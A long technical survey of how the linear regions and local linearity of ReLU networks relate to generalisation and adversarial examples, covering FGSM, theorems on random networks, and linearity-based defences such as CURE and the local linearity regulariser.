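They describe their results as empirical support for the earlier bounds on the generalisation gap that Sokolić and colleagues derived in terms of the Jacobian, using Xu and Mannor's algorithmic robustness. The experiments measure average sensitivity to small random changes, not the worst change an attacker could find.

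### Why a VC bound does not use the count

Theorists use the maximum number of linear regions to bound the VC dimension of ReLU networks. These bounds do not guarantee that a network with a low measured count will generalise, because the VC dimension depends on all the functions the architecture can compute.

Novak and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained on true labels and the other on random labels. Both networks fit all 50,000 training images. When labels are drawn at random from ten classes, accuracy on new images is about 10%, so the generalisation gap is about 90 percentage points. A bound based on the VC dimension, or on its multiclass equivalent, depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the confidence level. Because it must hold for any data, including randomly labelled data, it cannot be below about 90 percentage points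 for this architecture and number of examples. The bound is the same for the network trained on true labels, however well that network generalises and however few linear regions it has near its data.

A generalisation bound that improves when the count is low would have to apply to a smaller class of functions, such as those with at most k regions. Counting regions along a few paths cannot show that a network belongs to this class, because it leaves the rest of the input space unexamined. Even a function with a single region can memorise labels when the input has many dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so one affine function can fit any assignment of two labels to 3,073 points in general position. A useful bound would therefore also need to limit something else, such as the slope on each region.

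### Different regions at the same accuracy

If the number or size of regions determined generalisation, networks with similar accuracy should have similar regions. Zhang and Wu (2020) tested this in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* by training six networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They used two learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, and at each rate trained one network with dropout, one with batch normalisation and one with neither. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's pre-activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over a batch of examples. All six networks had between 97.5% and 98.3% test accuracy.

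A linear region is the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron. For the networks Zhang and Wu studied, these and the limits on pixel values make 4,640 inequalities, which they used to find the largest ball that fits inside a region. Batch normalisation produced the smallest balls, while dropout mainly narrowed the regions that contain a decision boundary. Batch normalisation and the smaller learning rate also usually increased the number of regions close to a test image.

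They then searched the region around each of 1,000 test images for the point most favourable to each of the ten classes. The table gives the average number of classes the network assigned somewhere in the region, and the average distance from the image to the farthest of these ten points.

| Training method | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Classes in the region | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
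| Plain | 0.001 | 97.8% | 1.12 | 26.4 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.001 | 97.9% | 1.08 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 97.5% | 1.01 | 25.3 |
| Plain | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 8.77 | 23.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 2.62 | 7.6 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 1.05 | 25.4 |

At the smaller learning rate, a typical region of the plain network contains inputs from almost nine classes, while a typical region of the dropout network contains inputs from only one. The two networks' accuracies differ by 0.2 percentage points.

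Zhang and Wu conclude that these results contradict Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different labels. The contradiction is only partial, because the search targets the most extreme points of each region, which are far from the test image. A distance of 23.8 is more than 40% of 56, the largest possible distance between two images on this scale. The conjecture may still hold for inputs as close together as an image and its attacked version.

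Zhang and Wu also compared the slopes of neighbouring regions. They moved away from each test image in directions that leave the differences between its class scores unchanged within its own region. The slopes that separate the two leading classes pointed in similar directions from one region to the next. An input can therefore cross many boundaries while the network's function changes very little, and a count of regions does not measure the size of that change.

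### Measuring the departure from a straight line

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, propose a measure that takes the affine functions into account. Draw a line between inputs x₀ and x₁, and let a be the function that changes at a constant rate from f(x₀) to f(x₁) along it. The absolute deviation is the area between f and a:

∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx

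For a network with several outputs, the measure combines the areas for each score into one norm. It differs from the local linearity error γ, which is the largest departure, in any direction, from the tangent at a point.

For the tent function between 0 and 2, a is zero and the absolute deviation is the area of the tent, which is 1. The ten-layer network has 512 tents of the same height in this interval, so it has 1,024 linear pieces instead of 2, but its absolute deviation is the same. Dividing its output by 512 keeps every piece but reduces the deviation to about 0.002. The measure therefore reflects how far a function departs from a line and is insensitive to how often it bends.

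Gamba and colleagues measured both quantities in two kinds of convolutional network, VGG8 and ResNet18. They used 1,024 closed paths, each joining a training image to copies of it shifted by up to 4 pixels. They moved along each path from one region to the next by calculating the distance to the next boundary, because earlier experiments had checked equally spaced points and could miss narrow regions.

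They first compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks that had to memorise some random labels, which requires a more irregular function. With 20% random labels, the absolute deviation was higher than with clean labels on essentially every path for both architectures. Region density was higher on 95% of paths for ResNet18 but on none for VGG8. Data augmentation, which should make the function smoother, lowered the deviation on at least 98% of paths, but in ResNet18 it raised the density on nearly all of them.

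The rank correlation between density and deviation across paths ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that both order the paths identically. Density is thus a noisy estimate of nonlinearity even within one trained network. Across all networks, deviation predicted test error better than density, and networks with the same density had very different test errors. This extends Novak and colleagues' result from fully connected to convolutional networks.

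### Wider networks with more regions and less nonlinearity

In their most informative experiment, Gamba and colleagues vary the width of ResNet18, up to its standard value of 64, on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. As width increases, test error first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit every training label (the interpolation threshold, here a width of 16), and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent.

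Absolute deviation was low for the narrowest networks, which could not fit the random labels. It rose to a peak at the threshold and then declined along with the test error. Region density increased with width throughout, but beyond the threshold the affine functions on neighbouring regions became more alike. Measured by absolute deviation, these networks became more nearly linear near the training images as their potential expressivity grew.

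This agrees in direction with Bubeck and Sellke's law, under which fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. But the law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, while the experiment measures deviation along short paths near the data. The deviation also depends on the scale of the network's scores, so if wider networks produce smaller scores, that could explain part of the decline. Dividing the tents by 512, for example, reduced their deviation without removing any kinks.

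The experiments on trained networks in this section used fully connected and convolutional networks on small images, so they are weak evidence about larger models of other kinds. For smooth activation functions, Zhang and Wu suggest counting regions after replacing the activation with a piecewise linear approximation, or defining soft regions in which every neuron is nearly linear by a measure like Qin and colleagues'. Absolute deviation works for smooth activations without modification, since the area between a curve and a line does not depend on kinks. Gamba and colleagues offer it as a check on region density, not as a new measure of generalisation. Its value depends on the chosen direction, and shifting an image by a few pixels is very different from the changes an attacker looks for.

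## Networks that are close to linear and still easy to fool

In Gamba and colleagues' experiment, networks past the interpolation threshold became closer to linear around the training images as their accuracy on new images improved. However, linearity does not guarantee robustness. An exactly linear score, with one linear region and a local linearity error γ of zero, can still change sign after a tiny perturbation. Similarly, ReLU networks with random weights are so close to linear around a typical input that one step along the gradient is enough to change their prediction.

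### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas early speculation blamed extreme nonlinearity. Take a linear score w·x, where w is a vector of weights and x is the input image. Adding a perturbation η to x changes the score by w·η. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the score increases most when η = ε·sign(w), which makes every term of w·η positive. With n weights of average absolute value m, the score grows by εmn.

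A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gives each one a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. A perturbation that matches the signs of the weights moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If the signs of the perturbation are random, most of the terms cancel and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. A classifier can therefore be stable under random noise but fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size and chooses their signs.

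Goodfellow and colleagues apply this idea to the loss of deep networks, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the attacked digits, with pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25. They also attacked a maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several linear functions. It misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

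Training the maxout network on noisy images hardly helped. Its error under attack was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training on attacked images reduced the error to 17.9%, although a stronger attack would probably have caused more errors.

The success of FGSM is only indirect evidence of linearity, because a gradient can also lead to the decision boundary of a curved function. Goodfellow and colleagues tested linearity more directly by tracking the class scores of one MNIST image along the attack direction. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified the same attacked image, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose score depends on the distance from a centre.

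### Why one step fools a random network

Networks start training with random weights, and theorists can analyse networks in this state in detail. The simplest case is a linear score w·x, where w has length 1 and a random direction. Suppose the input x has length √d, so that its entries are about 1 in size. In high dimensions w is nearly perpendicular to x, and the distance from x to the decision boundary, |w·x|, is typically about 1. For d = 3,072, x has length 55, so a perturbation of about 2% of its length is typically enough to change the answer.

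The same argument works for a network if its gradient stays nearly constant over such distances. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the arithmetic. Suppose that the output at x is at most a in size, the gradient there has norm at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within distance 2a/C. Moving that distance against the gradient then lowers the output by at least

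(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative.

Three earlier papers prove results of this kind for fully connected networks with independent random weights: *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021), and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021). Each theorem shows that, for a fixed input, the attack works for most random weights. The table gives perturbation lengths for an input of length √d.

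| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number, ReLU | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | About √(log d), found with many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One, smooth activation | Anything up to nearly exponential in d | Constant, found in one step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One, ReLU | From about d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24) | Constant, found in one step |
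| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number, ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | Constant for a given depth, found in one step |

Daniely and Schacham prove that the gradient cannot become small near x, but not that the network is nearly linear there. Within a distance of about √(log d), only about log d of the clearly active neurons in each layer can switch off, so a fixed share of the layer stays on. Because each layer is much narrower than the one before, the weights of the remaining neurons pass on signals in every direction without shrinking them by more than a constant factor. The norm of the gradient therefore stays above a constant. An attacker who always follows the current gradient will reach the boundary, but the gradient might change direction, so the proof does not guarantee that one straight step will work.

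### Nearly linear across thousands of region boundaries

Bubeck and colleagues prove near-linearity for networks with a smooth activation. They show that the output is about 1 in size, the gradient norm is roughly constant, and the second derivatives are at most about 1/√d, up to logarithms. Over a distance R, the gradient can therefore change by only about R/√d, and γ is at most about R²/(2√d). With d = 3,072 and R = 2, the bound on γ is 0.04, ignoring constants and logarithms. Following the gradient over the same distance can change the output by about 2.

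ReLU has no useful second derivative, so the proof instead counts the neurons that switch on or off between x and x + δ. For a neuron with random weights, the probability of switching is the angle between these two inputs divided by 180°. For a perturbation of length 2 at right angles to an input of length 55, the angle is about 2° and the probability is about 1.16%. In a hidden layer of 200,000 neurons, about 2,300 switch, so the perturbation crosses about 2,300 boundaries between linear regions.

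The gradient still changes little, because the contributions of the switching neurons have random signs and mostly cancel. For a direction chosen independently of the weights, the gradient changes by about √0.0115, or 0.11, while its norm is about 0.71. This network is highly nonlinear around x as measured by region density, but its linearity error is small. If such networks were exactly linear, a step of length 2 along the gradient would flip the sign of the output for about 95% of them.

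An attacker chooses a direction after seeing the weights, so the bound must hold for every direction. Bubeck and colleagues check a fine grid of perturbations and then bound how much the gradient can change between neighbouring grid points. Up to 4d neurons may switch on or off between neighbours, which can change the gradient by about √(d/k), where d is the input dimension and k is the width of the hidden layer. This is why the theorem for ReLU requires the hidden layer to be wider than the input.

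They also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. The average length of the step that changed the answer stayed about the same as d grew, while the length of the input grew as √d. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a step along the gradient changed the answer for all 10,000 samples. That success rate is less informative for small inputs, because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which can be longer than the input.

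### Deeper and convolutional networks

Bartlett and colleagues extend the result to deeper ReLU networks by splitting the change in the gradient into one term per layer. Each term combines the neurons that switch on or off in that layer with the weights before and after it. The narrowest earlier layer determines how many dimensions the neighbourhood of x can occupy, and so how fine a grid the proof needs. With ℓ hidden layers, the gradient has norm at least 1/2^(ℓ+1), and over the relevant distance it changes by at most 1/(ℓ log D)^ℓ, where D is the largest width.

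For ℓ hidden layers, the proof assumes that the smallest width is at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) for some constant C. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, a network of equal widths would need more than 10⁷⁸⁰ neurons per layer. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit, so the experiments by Bubeck and colleagues are better evidence about networks of ordinary size.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that very deep random networks, by contrast, probably give almost the same output for all inputs of length 1 if they have at least d³ hidden layers and enough neurons in each. A wide random ReLU layer reduces the angle between two inputs. Inputs that start at right angles are about 71° apart after one layer and 60° after two, and the angle continues to shrink. Such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives every input the same answer, which also makes it useless as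 a classifier.

Later work removes some of the conditions. According to Daniely and Mehalel, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) drops the limits on width, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks, but its perturbations are larger than necessary and it gives no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel prove that one gradient step of constant length produces an adversarial example for random convolutional networks with probability at least 0.95. Their proof uses a Fourier decomposition to split each convolution into small blocks, and shows that no layer stretches a signal by more than a constant factor. The proof requires constant depth, widths that do not grow too much between layers, and a smooth activation. They conjecture that the result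 also holds for ReLU.

### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear explanation should compare the change εmn with the score w·x. The change grows with the number of pixels, but the score can grow just as fast, in which case enlarging the images gives the attacker no advantage. They tested this by training a linear classifier on MNIST 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations of length 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

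They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier is robust. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained linear classifier had weights near zero on the left half and equal weights on the right half. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker must turn the whole right half grey, and at that point a person would also be unsure of the class.

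Tanay and Griffin's examples disagree with the theorems because their weights relate differently to the input. Random weights are nearly perpendicular to any fixed input, so for typical inputs the score grows only as √d, while the effect of an aligned perturbation grows as d. In the examples, training aligned the weights with the difference between the classes, and both quantities grew as d. The perturbation size of 1/√d times the input's length therefore depends on random weights and may not apply after training.

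Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting a linear boundary from 9° to 81° towards the second direction changes the answer for only 0.2% of inputs, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input. Both classifiers have γ = 0 everywhere and nearly the same accuracy, so neither quantity can be used to tell which is more robust. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, penalising large weights (regularisation) controlled the tilt. With too little regularisation, the classifier overfitted the training data and became easier to fool.

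*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a different objection, based on trained networks. Images and their FGSM versions were in different linear regions, and lines in the FGSM direction crossed more regions than lines in random directions. The paper takes this to refute the linear explanation. The finding does refute the claim that an image and its FGSM version share one affine function, but the network can still be nearly linear between them. In the random ReLU network above, the gradient changes by about 15% across thousands of region boundaries.

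### What gradient descent finds

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close to linear. Daniely and Schacham attacked networks with one to seven hidden layers, trained to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. They scaled each image to a Euclidean norm of 28, and for most images the attack succeeded at a distance of a few units. That distance is broadly on the scale the theorem gives for random weights.

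Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on d-dimensional inputs that have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network can be built with one neuron per training example, each with a bias that keeps it inactive except near its example. When the inputs are exactly perpendicular, changing this network's classification of any training example takes a perturbation of about √d/4 or more.

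Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier results show that if it fits all the labels under the logistic loss, the parameter vector converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest parameters that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Vardi and colleagues prove that every such stationary point is fragile. With m training examples, at least a share c of them in each class, a perturbation of length about √d/(c√m) reverses the network's answer. The same perturbation, with its sign chosen by class, works for every example. The result holds for any width and any starting weights.

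Suppose there are 1,024 perpendicular examples in 3,072 dimensions, half in each class. This is about the most the theorem allows in that dimension. The robust network withstands perturbations of up to about 13.9, while the bound for the trained network is about 3.5, ignoring constants.

A simple linear score shows why keeping parameters small favours fragile networks. Summing the training inputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label, and dividing by d gives a weight vector w of length 0.58. The score w·x is exactly 1 or −1 on every training example, and two ReLU neurons can compute it. After the best rescaling, half the sum of squared parameters is about 1.2 for this network and about 1,025 for the robust network with one neuron per example.

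The linear network's decision boundary is only 1/0.58, or 1.7, from every training example, although the examples have length 55. Gradient flow need not end at this network, but wherever it ends, the perturbation in the theorem points along the same vector w.

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers only training examples, so it does not show that the fragile networks generalise. The linear network suggests how they could. If each training example is the centre of a cluster, and new inputs are created by adding noise of length 28 in random directions, the noise typically moves the score by 0.29. Fewer than one new input in 1,000 is then misclassified, even though a perturbation of length 1.7 is enough to fool the network on a cluster centre. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, for clustered data, gradient flow leads to two-layer ReLU networks that generalise well but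 can be fooled by small adversarial perturbations.

The limit on the number of examples excludes most real datasets. Vardi and colleagues relax it by counting only the examples whose score is exactly 1, the minimum. In their experiments, the perturbation from the theorem also changed the network's answer for almost all examples in datasets with many more examples than input dimensions, and the size of the perturbation did not depend on the network's width.

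For a linear score, the distance to the decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the norm of its gradient. This distance is 1.7 for the linear network trained on perpendicular examples and about 35 for the classifier of half-black and half-white images, although γ is zero for both. A small γ means the gradient accurately predicts the effect of a perturbation, but the predicted effect, δ·∇f(x), can still be large enough to change the answer.

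## Training the loss to be locally linear

To make a network robust, a training method has to keep both γ and the gradient small. Qin and colleagues base their method on an inequality that adds the two, with γ measured on the loss.

### The two-term inequality

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at an input x, and let δ be any perturbation of size at most ε. Adding and subtracting the change that the gradient predicts gives

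ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·∇ℓ(x) + [ ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) ]

By definition, the expression in brackets has an absolute value of at most γ(ε, x). The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The proof requires only that ℓ has a gradient at x, so the inequality also holds for a class score.

Either term can account for the whole change. The linear CIFAR-10 score in the last section has γ = 0, so an attacker moves it by 0.96 through the gradient term alone. For the tent classifier at x = 2.2, with an allowance of 0.8, the gradient is zero, so γ accounts for the entire rise in loss from 0.47 at x = 2.2 to 0.74 at x = 1.4.

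The inequality therefore shows how Goodfellow and colleagues can blame linearity for adversarial examples while Qin and colleagues promote it as a defence. Making the loss linear removes the second term but leaves the first, which may be large or small.

A cross-entropy loss below log 2, or 0.693, means the correct class has a probability above one half. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the gradient term is at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. No attack within that limit can succeed if the loss at x, this maximum and γ add up to less than 0.693. For the tent at x = 0.9 with ε = 0.2, the sum is 0.513 + 0.080 + 0.080 = 0.673, so no allowed change can make the classification wrong. The calculation gives no guarantee for a real network, because Qin and colleagues estimate γ with a 50-step search that can miss the worst point.

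### Why a small γ can be enough

Qin and colleagues argue that, for standard losses, a small γ also limits the gradient term. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, so a perturbation that moves the scores far enough to change the loss a lot usually also makes the loss deviate from its first-order approximation.

The argument is easiest to follow with two classes. Let p be the probability of the correct class, and let Δ be the change in the score in its favour that the network's gradient predicts for δ. The gradient term is then (1 − p)·|Δ|. The curvature of the loss adds about ½·p(1 − p)·Δ², which we can call the bend. Eliminating Δ gives

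|δ·∇ℓ(x)| = √( (2(1 − p)/p) · bend )

The bend is at most γ + e, where e is the error made by treating the network's scores as linear and the loss as quadratic in them. For any number of classes, Qin and colleagues prove that

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ(ε, x) + e) )

At x = 0.5 with radius 0.4, the tent has p = 0.5 and γ of about 0.02. The bound is 0.28, and the largest actual value of the gradient term is 0.2.

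The argument works only if e is small, so it already assumes that the scores are close to linear in the input. It also requires p to be well above zero, because when a network is confidently wrong, the loss is almost linear in the score and γ can be tiny while the gradient is large. The square root weakens the bound further, because making γ a hundred times smaller reduces the limit on the gradient term only tenfold.

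Qin and colleagues got 49.38% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they penalised γ alone, and 51.13% when they also penalised the gradient term. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where the accuracies were 41.3% and 47.0%.

### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had already found that adversarial training makes the loss more linear. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on ordinary images and trained them for a few more epochs on attacked images. At 100 test images, they computed the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the loss curves in different directions, fell sharply after the extra training on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

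To see what curvature has to do with robustness, suppose the loss is exactly quadratic near x and must rise by c before the answer changes. Let ‖g‖ be the length of its gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A perturbation of length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r shows that a successful perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

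With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the minimum length is close to 1 with almost no curvature, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.25 when ν is 24. With no curvature, doubling the gradient also reduces it to 0.5. Curvature plays the same role as γ in this quadratic model, because the loss at distance r differs from its first-order approximation by at most ½r² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the shortest successful perturbation. It has the same form as the lower bound but replaces ‖g‖ with the size of the gradient's component along the direction of strongest curvature. The two bounds coincide when the gradient lies exactly along that direction. In the CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 before training on attacked images and 0.90 afterwards.

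Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), uses this alignment to avoid computing the whole Hessian. It takes a step of length h in the direction z given by the signs of the gradient, computes the gradient again, and penalises the squared length of the change:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The step must be finite because a ReLU network's scores have zero second derivatives inside a linear region. A finite step can cross region boundaries and detect changes in slope between regions. CURE needs two gradient computations per image, while a strong training attack needs about ten.

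On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, 20 epochs of CURE raised the adversarial accuracy of a wide residual network from 0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. For ResNet-18, the figures were 36.3% and 43.7%. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD, leaving 44.5%, so neither result suggests gradient masking.

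Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness gained from adversarial training. Their experiment supports a causal role for the penalty, since CURE does not train on the loss of attacked images. But the penalty does not isolate curvature. If training makes every gradient ten times smaller, the penalty becomes a hundred times smaller, even when the loss bends just as much relative to its slope. CURE can therefore reduce both terms of Qin and colleagues' inequality, so we can't tell from its success which reduction makes the network robust.

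### The local linearity regulariser

CURE checks the loss in one direction and at one distance. Qin and colleagues instead search the whole allowed neighbourhood for the point where the first-order approximation is worst. For each batch of training images, their method has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary loss ℓ(x) and its gradient ∇ℓ(x) at each image.
2. Start from a random perturbation δ and take a few gradient steps that increase |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, moving δ back into the neighbourhood whenever it leaves.
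3. Use the final perturbation, δ*, to estimate γ and the gradient term |δ*·∇ℓ(x)|.
4. Update the network's weights to reduce ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|.

The constants λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The last step requires differentiating a gradient, which is why the method uses softplus. Qin and colleagues gradually increase the radius from zero early in training. Adversarial training searches for the point with the highest loss, whereas this search can end at a point with low loss if the first-order approximation is badly wrong there.

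Measurements of γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 motivated the method. When the training attack took one or two steps, γ rose to around 10, which is large given that a network that assigns all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. The networks trained with one or two steps had 0% adversarial accuracy, while those trained with 4, 8 and 16 steps reached 45.91%, 46.03% and 46.14%. These results show only a correlation between linearity and robustness, because a stronger training attack can improve both.

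The next table compares training methods on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255. All the networks are Wide-ResNet-28-8 (28 layers, eight times the standard width) with softplus activations. The weak attack takes 20 signed gradient steps. The strongest attack takes 200 steps towards each wrong class and restarts from 20 random points.

| Training method | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
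|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| Local linearity regulariser | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training gives the highest accuracy under the weak attack but the third highest under the strongest. Its accuracy falls by 8.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the local linearity regulariser. We would expect this if linearity makes evaluation more reliable, because a single step finds the worst point when the loss is exactly linear. The regularised network also has the highest accuracy under the strongest attack, so it is more robust as well as easier to evaluate. TRADES loses only 2.2 points, although it does not penalise γ directly.

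On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, the regulariser reached 47.0% adversarial accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Both figures are for a ResNet-152 on the first 1,000 test images. Qin and colleagues left out their strongest attack here because it would have to target a thousand classes, so the true accuracies may be lower. At 16/255, the regulariser lost its advantage, with 6.1% accuracy under attack and 51.2% without one, compared with 6.3% and 64.1% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues suggest that 16/255 is too large a change for the test to be meaningful, since some attacks of this size erased objects or added faint new ones.

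### Speed and the choice of baseline

Training the ImageNet network with the regulariser took 7 hours on 128 Google TPU processors, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. It was about five times faster because it used 2 search steps instead of 30 attack steps. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with two search steps and the γ penalty alone had 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0% for Qin and colleagues' two-step adversarial training.

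Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, show that two-step adversarial training can avoid this failure. With a different learning-rate schedule and a step size of half the allowed change, they reached 48.43% on the smaller ResNet-18. Their PGD attack, with 50 steps and ten restarts, differs from Qin and colleagues' strongest attack, so the two scores are not exactly comparable. They argue that the gap is still significant, because such attacks had differed by only about one percentage point on another CIFAR-10 network. The fivefold speed-up is therefore relative to a slow baseline, and a well-tuned adversarial method might achieve much of the same speed-up.

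### Later results under AutoAttack

AutoAttack, now the standard for comparison, did not exist when Qin and colleagues published, but their strongest attack resembles its targeted parts. Their highest CIFAR-10 result was 52.81%, from a 40-layer network. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71% under AutoAttack by training a larger network on attacked synthetic images.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) lists 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack for a large Swin Transformer on ImageNet at 4/255. That network was also adversarially trained. The highest scores of 2024 therefore did not require an explicit linearity penalty. However, these networks differ from Qin and colleagues' in architecture and training data, so the scores do not show that adversarial training is better for a fixed network.

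### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes the least compute when it uses the single-step attack FGSM. This often works for a while and then fails within a single epoch, which is called catastrophic overfitting. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's example, this happened around epoch 23 to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

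Gradient alignment measures local linearity. It is the average cosine between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed distance. It is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was finding nearly the worst points.

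FGSM training checks only one point around each image. The network can reduce its loss at that point either by becoming robust or by bending the loss so that the single step lands somewhere harmless. The tent classifier does the second at x = 1.8, where a full step skips the whole interval of wrong answers. Once the loss bends like this, the harmful points are no longer used in training, so training doesn't correct them.

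Even a tiny network can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single layer of four convolutional filters (small patterns of weights applied to every patch of the image). During the collapse, one filter came to resemble a Laplace filter, which responds to differences between a pixel and its neighbours and so amplifies noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

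The filter's output was negative on most patches of a clean image, so most of its ReLUs were off. Small random noise switched nearly half of them on. Suppose there are 100 patches with equal output weights, and the ReLU is on for 2 of them before the noise and 50 after. The cosine between the gradients before and after is then at most 2/√(2 × 50), or 0.2. The neurons that switch dominate the gradient here, whereas their effects mostly cancel in Bubeck and colleagues' random networks.

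Random starting weights help explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a one-layer convolutional network with enough random filters and patches has an alignment of at least 0.5, whatever the size of the perturbation. Their ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 at the start of training.

### Keeping a single step accurate

One earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point. On CIFAR-10 this raised the largest workable perturbation from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 adversarial accuracy still collapsed to 0%. Its inventors thought it helped by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by making a ten-step PGD attack change every pixel by exactly the maximum allowed, which removes the variety. Adversarial accuracy stayed about the same, at 50.64% compared with 50.48%.

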